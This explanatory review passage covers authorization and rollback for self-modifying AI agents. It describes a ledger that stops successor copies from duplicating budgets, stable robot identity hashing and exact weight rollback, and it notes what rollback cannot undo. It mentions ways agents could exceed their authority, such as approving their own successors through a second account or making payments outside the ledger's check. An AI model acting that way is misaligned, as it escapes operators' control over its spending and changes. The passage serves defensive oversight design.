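An approved change can still give agents more authority than anyone intended if it creates several successors. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units. It produces two modified successors, and each passes a check that it has no more authority than the original. If both inherit the full budget, together they can spend 200 units.

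Their solution is a ledger that the agents can't edit. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger deactivates the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so both can't act at once. When an agent splits into several, the ledger retires the original and divides what remains of its budget. At all times,

amount already spent + budgets of all active agents ≤ original grant

If the original has spent 25 of its 100 units, its two successors might receive 40 and 35.

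Each new version gets a new identity, even if its code matches an earlier version's. The ledger also records all its ancestors. If someone revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant loses it, and a copy that was offline at the time fails the check on its next action. A party under separate control from the proposer must approve each new version, so an agent can't approve its successor through a second account.

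Zhu and Wang prove that these protections hold under ten assumptions. One is that every relevant action passes through the ledger's check, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that finds another way to make payments. Another is that the records are authentic, which the prototype doesn't ensure by itself because it doesn't verify who is calling it or check cryptographic signatures.

In tests, the prototype allowed all 14 legitimate requests and blocked all 18 forbidden ones. A simpler rule that checked each new version separately got 29 of the 32 right, and its mistakes included letting copies duplicate a budget. A rule that rejected every modified agent got 18 right, because it also blocked all the legitimate requests. The team wrote both the cases and the simplified rules, so the perfect score shows that the prototype follows its design but doesn't show that it would stop an unfamiliar attack.

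The team also interrupted a handover at 16 points. The system recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it four times, and never left both versions active. The team then connected the prototype to two public projects for self-modifying agents, with one real change in each.

### One identity for a changing robot

Giving every version a new identity makes it clear who holds which permission, but it complicates the records of a robot that changes often. Qin and colleagues' ICAN-DEPLOY design instead leaves skill versions out of a robot's identity hash, so the hash stays the same during a canary trial and after promotion.

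The hash covers the robot's skill names, instructions, policy files and assigned persona, as well as the version of the software that runs it. Changing one word of the instructions therefore gives the robot a new identity.

Two lists kept outside the hash show which versions are running. One contains the active version of each skill, and the other contains any version on trial. Promotion moves the new version to the active list in one step, and a failed trial removes it from the trial list.

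In simulation, the team crashed the monitoring software during 50 trials of the new version, and the robot returned to the old version every time. When they removed the code that handles such crashes, the robot kept using the new version after the trial ended in all 50 cases. This is the most informative of their tests, because a designer could easily forget that code.

The identity never changed in the other trials, which follows almost directly from leaving the versions out of the hash. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their claim may be true by definition. To address this, they added the versions to the hash for comparison, and the robot then had three identities in every trial. They also checked all 38 reachable states of a simplified model, but none of this work involved a physical robot.

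If a robot keeps the same identity, an inspector can easily find all its records from before, during and after an update, but would still need the list of active versions.

### Removing an update to the weights exactly

When an agent learns by changing its weights, the operator may want to restore the approved model exactly. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for language models whose weights have been compressed to four bits each.

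Compression rounds each weight to one of 16 values, multiplied by a scale that neighbouring weights share. Suppose the possible values near one weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, and this interval is the weight's "cell". If training moves the weight from 0.20 to 0.23, the model behaves slightly differently, but the weight still rounds to 0.2. A separate file stores the difference of 0.03, and subtracting it restores the original weight.

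The training method keeps each weight inside its cell by calculating it as

new weight = released weight + *M* × tanh(*s* × *u*)

Here *u* is what the model learns, *s* is a fixed factor, and *M* is no larger than the distance to the nearest edge of the cell. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the change can't exceed *M*. In the example, *M* is 0.05.

In tests on published models, 83% to 99% of a set of real facts were written into the cells. The largest test covered 24 billion weights, all of which rounded back to the released values. But the guarantee can fail. In each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth consecutive update.

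Removing an unmerged LoRA add-on also restores the original model, but in-cell learning limits how far each weight can move. In all 16 runs that allowed a comparison, confining an update to the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

Small changes to many weights can ruin a model. When Liu and colleagues forced an update from a failed training run into the cells, every weight stayed within its limits, but the model's perplexity was about 2 million. A working model in the study scored between 11 and 29, depending on the text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely words.

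Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the released model remain valid after an update. In one series of six updates, scores fell by 3 to 5 points on three general tests and by 13.7 points on a fourth, HellaSwag. The cells also fill up, so later updates have less room. The operator can make room by rounding the updated weights to new values, but that creates a new release. Between 1% and 35% of the stored codes in the new release differed from the old ones.

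As with LoRA, the approver has to test the combined model, and the signatures must cover both files. A device that checks only the released file would accept any update on top of it, including the one that produced a perplexity of 2 million.

### What restoring a configuration can't undo

Even an exact rollback changes only what the system does next. Wei and colleagues point out that a rollback can't repair a worn or bent robot part, heal an injury or restore a missed chance to treat a patient. Actions inside a computer, such as paying a fraudster or sending an email that reveals a customer's data, can be just as permanent.

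Restoring too much can also cause harm. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 units spends 90 because of a faulty skill. If the operator restores a complete backup, including the old budget, the agent can spend another 100. Zhu and Wang avoid this by treating a rollback as a new version with old code. In their test, an agent's successor could spend only the 10 units that were left. Their system doesn't try to reverse the payments.

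A faulty version can also influence the agent after being replaced, because later versions may use memories, skills or training data that it wrote. In Wactorz, for example, an operator could return the pump agent to its previous model while the trainer still has readings from when the faulty model was in control. If those readings are wrong or unusual, the next candidate may learn the same fault.

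Gong and colleagues therefore recommend tracing everything that came from the faulty version and isolating or retesting it. They also propose an experiment to test whether a fault has lasting effects. Researchers introduce a harmful input, let the agent learn from it, remove the input but keep everything the agent has learned, and then test the agent. They then repair the agent and let it continue learning to see whether the fault returns. An agent that passes a test immediately after a rollback may still have the faulty skill stored under another name.

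Because rollback can't reverse these effects, some limits have to apply before the agent acts. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops, speed and force limits, and authorisation checks outside the part of the system that an agent can edit. They add that "creating capabilities must not confer authority." An agent that writes a program for making bank transfers should still need permission to make a transfer.

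They also recommend recording which version of the rules produced each decision. If a rule change makes an agent wrongly reject applications for a public benefit, restoring the old rules helps only future applicants. With that record, the agency can find the people it rejected under the faulty rules and reopen their cases.
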